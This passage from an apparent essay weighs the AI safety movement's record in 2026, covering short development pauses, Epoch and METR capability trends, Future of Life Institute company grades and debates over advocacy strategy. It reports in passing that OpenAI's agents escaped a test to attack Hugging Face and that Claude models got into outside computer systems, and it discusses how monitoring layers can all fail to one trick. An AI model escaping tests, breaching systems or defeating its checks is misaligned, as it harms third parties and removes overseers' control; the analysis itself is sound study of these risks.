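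Only the companies reached the fourth step. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not exist if their founders hadn't feared AI, and the industry would look different without them. But critics say their main effect was to speed up AI, so reaching this step doesn't mean the world became safer. The clearest small gain is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from general release for about four months in 2026, while selected organisations used it to find weaknesses in software.

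For the other levers, the tally includes only changed decisions because nobody can trace what happened next. For example, government testers got companies to repair their safeguards, but no one can point to an attack that the repairs prevented.

Most of the losses came when people outside the movement stopped cooperating. Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft undid the board's vote, and OpenAI's executives refused to give the Superalignment team its chips. Anthropic's promise to pause is the exception, because safety advocates both made and withdrew it.

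### Did development slow down?

A large slowdown would be visible in industry-wide measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it would grow about a millionfold in a decade.

Epoch also combines many tests into one capability index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Between GPT-5 and Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, even though OpenAI had restricted some of its work on Astra that August.

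METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos that METR tested in March 2026. That is at least eight doublings in three years, or about one every four and a half months. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so its chart is no help in judging the pauses of summer 2026.

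Development didn't slow down while advocates were gaining positions. The curves would look the same if advocates had no effect, or if Anthropic's caution had slowed development about as much as its competition with OpenAI sped it up. But the curves make it hard to believe that the influence strategy has delayed development by years.

### What a two-week halt is worth

The pauses were too short to change these trends much. If a time horizon doubles every *D* days, a complete halt of *t* days loses *t*/*D* of a doubling, or fractional growth of 2^(*t*/*D*) − 1.

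By recent estimates, the length of tasks AI models can do doubles about every four months, or 122 days. A complete two-week halt therefore loses 14/122, or about 0.115, of a doubling, which is a factor of about 1.08 (2^0.115). Without the halt, a developer whose best model could do 16-hour tasks would have reached about 17 hours and 20 minutes by the end of the two weeks. The halt delays that by two weeks.

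METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which raises the growth forgone to about 12 per cent. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, it would be about 5 per cent.

OpenAI's August pause set the company back less than this, because it covered reinforcement learning and the company announced no halt to pretraining. Its engineers could also prepare the next runs while they waited, and most of its competitors carried on. Two weeks of progress at 15 points a year is about 0.6 of a point on Epoch's index. Epoch's tables have differed by 0.4 of a point on a single model's score, so nobody could detect the pause in the index.

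Longer delays matter more because the growth compounds. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would have forgone about 27 per cent growth in the horizon if all its other work had stopped too, which it did not. A 90-day delay, the longest Amodei proposed in November, would forgo growth of about two-thirds. A year's delay would forgo three doublings, leaving the horizon at an eighth of what it would otherwise have been.

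OpenAI paused to repair its security, and a two-week pause can do that without slowing the industry. The sum matters more to people who hoped such pauses would give alignment research time to catch up.

### Safety's share of the effort

The large developers publish little about how much of their research goes to safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, said it had more than ten, whose work was mostly on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

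The $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 is about 2.5 per cent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic alone must pay, mostly for computing, in the year after September 2026. McAleese estimated that there were 600 technical safety workers worldwide in 2025, about one for every nine people Anthropic now employs. These rough comparisons leave out companies' own spending on safety, which is probably most of the total.

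Something like a before-and-after comparison is possible only for computing power inside OpenAI. The company's Superalignment team reportedly got 1 or 2 per cent of it. In 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the agents' own work. That is a much larger commitment, but it goes to monitoring models OpenAI already has, whereas Superalignment was supposed to learn how to control models that nobody had built yet.

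### The company grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times since November 2024. In the latest round, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and the institute averaged the reviewers' grades.

The earlier grades come partly from other reports. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives Anthropic's first grade and an upper limit on the other companies' grades. United Nations University gives the first grades of Meta and xAI, and Asianet Newsable reported the July 2025 grades.

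| Company | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

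The institute is an advocate, and one of its reviewers runs Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047. So its grades are best read as a measure of how far companies do what safety advocates ask, which is still useful for judging the advocates' influence over companies.

By that measure, a company's founders matter up to a point. Anthropic has come first each time, and in July 2026 it scored 2.66 on a scale where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. But xAI, whose founder has warned about AI for more than a decade, scored 0.65, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Mistral, the leading European company, came last with 0.33, although the EU has the strictest law. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the EU could impose fines, so Mistral's score isn't a test of enforcement.

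Changes between editions are harder to interpret. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could explain some of the drop in OpenAI's grade. Meta's steady rise from F to D+ is stronger evidence of real change, and the reviewers credited the company's more detailed safety framework.

The companies scored lowest on "existential safety", meaning plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six failed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said reviewers of the previous edition found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely (Fortune, 2025).

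The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. OpenAI told the institute that the company had deployed its latest model widely in-house before outsiders finished testing it. OpenAI also had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside authority if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk.

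The evidence predates the summer's break-ins, so the grades don't reflect the pauses, the embedded evaluators or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Each would probably have raised someone's score, though the break-ins themselves would have lowered it.

### "Have we already lost?"

Some advocates have judged the strategy more harshly than their opponents have. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part series that appeared in April, was the work of someone who had helped to write METR's first post on responsible scaling policies. It describes the plan that many advocates were following in 2024:

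- Buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop if their models became dangerous.
- Build AI systems good enough to speed up research, and learn to control them well enough to use them.
- Turn their work into technical and political solutions to the dangers of superintelligence.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon and that people could not solve alignment without help, so advocates invested heavily in Anthropic, in testing models for dangerous abilities and in ways to control existing systems. They put the least thought into the last part, and many hoped to improvise. One commenter replied that this had been the plan of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, while others in the field were working on alternatives.

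According to the series, advocates largely carried out the plan, so lack of effort alone can't explain its disappointing results. The writer concludes in the second part that individual companies' promises, including Anthropic's, seem unlikely to hold. AI had advanced quickly enough that full automation of coding by 2028 was possible, and the most ambitious technical research had not paid off. The American government opposed AI safety outright. Anthropic now employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so any mistake or self-serving belief there would affect most of the movement.

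Commenters disputed the point about Anthropic most. One thought it plausible for technical work but said other groups still led in governance, forecasting and public opinion. Another supported the technical claim by pointing out that many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models and that the big companies publish late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months finding something the companies already know.

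The third part nevertheless answers no to the title's question. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams had survived. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which made it more realistic to plan on a careful company taking the lead. Voters distrusted AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Existing methods of controlling models had worked for longer than some people expected, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage its developer's work.

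Events since April have undermined the last of these reasons. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test to attack Hugging Face in July, though they weren't sabotaging OpenAI's research. The series also expressed hope that test results would carry over to real use, but in Anthropic's case they did not. After its Claude models got into outside computer systems, the company admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of anything so serious.

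The year also gave some reason to view voluntary promises more favorably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have contributed to the tighter controls on Astra in August. That is close to what METR had wanted such policies to do, though the framework didn't make OpenAI stop.

### Being right about AI

The movement's record looks better when judged by its forecasts. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but some people at effective altruist conferences were already choosing careers on the assumption that AI would transform society. Most computer scientists, banks and insurers were not preparing for this. Some journalists who thought in 2015 that AI was distracting the movement from global poverty now say that they were wrong and that they take its other strange-sounding predictions more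 seriously as a result.

Sceptics answer that predicting events well is different from changing them. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before 2015, and politicians might have worried about chatbots without advocates' help. Companies also have commercial reasons to study how their models work, since customers don't want a product nobody understands.

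Defenders reply that government institutes have more and better staff because of the movement, that groups such as METR and Redwood exist because of it, and that work done earlier is worth more. Sceptics fairly object that more staff and research are means to an end and don't establish that the danger has fallen. Defenders used to be able to answer that AI was too weak to cause a disaster, so nobody could yet have prevented one, but that answer is less complete after the July attack.

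### Quiet work and public pressure

Advocates also disagree about where to push. Those who favour quiet work point out that a few officials often make the important decisions. In France, for instance, two or three people close to the president and ministers may have more influence on AI policy than the whole parliament, because the EU has already passed the main law. An adviser who arrives with urgent warnings may get only one meeting, while one who helps with whatever an official is working on that month may get a call later, when the official has a question about AI risk.

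This kind of access is fragile. RAND's contribution to Biden's order, for example, lasted until the next president took office. Quiet work is also hard to correct, because outsiders can't criticise a memo they never see. When access depends on a small set of officials, one clumsy group can lose it for everybody. Groups are also tempted to protect their access by never saying anything officials don't want to hear.

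The two camps also often differ over a technical question. People who work with officials are usually content to add another layer of protection, such as an audit or a rule on reporting incidents. If four layers each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. If a capable model can defeat every layer with the same trick, all four will miss it one time in ten. Government audits and liability rules probably fail for different reasons, but several technical checks on the same model may fail for the same reason.

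Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues for speaking openly. He started the campaign through which the group ControlAI briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. He thinks most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or what it would take to prevent it, while think tanks worry about respectability and act as if the difficulty were persuading people.

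Since he wrote that in February, Coxon's resignation and the break-ins have made the subject much better known. Congress still hasn't passed a law. Disputes over state powers and over who could block a model held it up, and telling more people about the danger would not have settled them, though it might have made delay politically riskier for the senators.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a different criticism, that a technical community obsessed with extinction raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. The piece was prompted by a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety groups condemned. Protests that ask chief executives to pause if everyone else does will attract a limited number of people, and others frightened by the same warnings may find other outlets for their fear. A broader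 coalition would have its own difficulty, since many of its members would care more about jobs or data centres than about extinction.

Some campaigners think the approaches help each other, because a demand to stop AI altogether makes an audit law look moderate. They admit that company staff talk to them less freely as a result.

Events have sometimes persuaded people when neither approach had. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reading Yudkowsky's list of the dangers in 2022, finding it convincing and doing little about it. The attack on Hugging Face made the danger feel real. If even a regular reader of the movement's arguments needed an incident, better briefings alone are unlikely to have moved most legislators.

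*Plan 1 and Plan 2* presents the choice as either stopping the race by international agreement or trying to make it go well from inside. Its writer spent three and a half years on alignment research and knows Paul Christiano's arguments well, but can't see how they justify a low estimate of the danger when competition leaves so little room for safety. The writer is now moving to work on an agreement.
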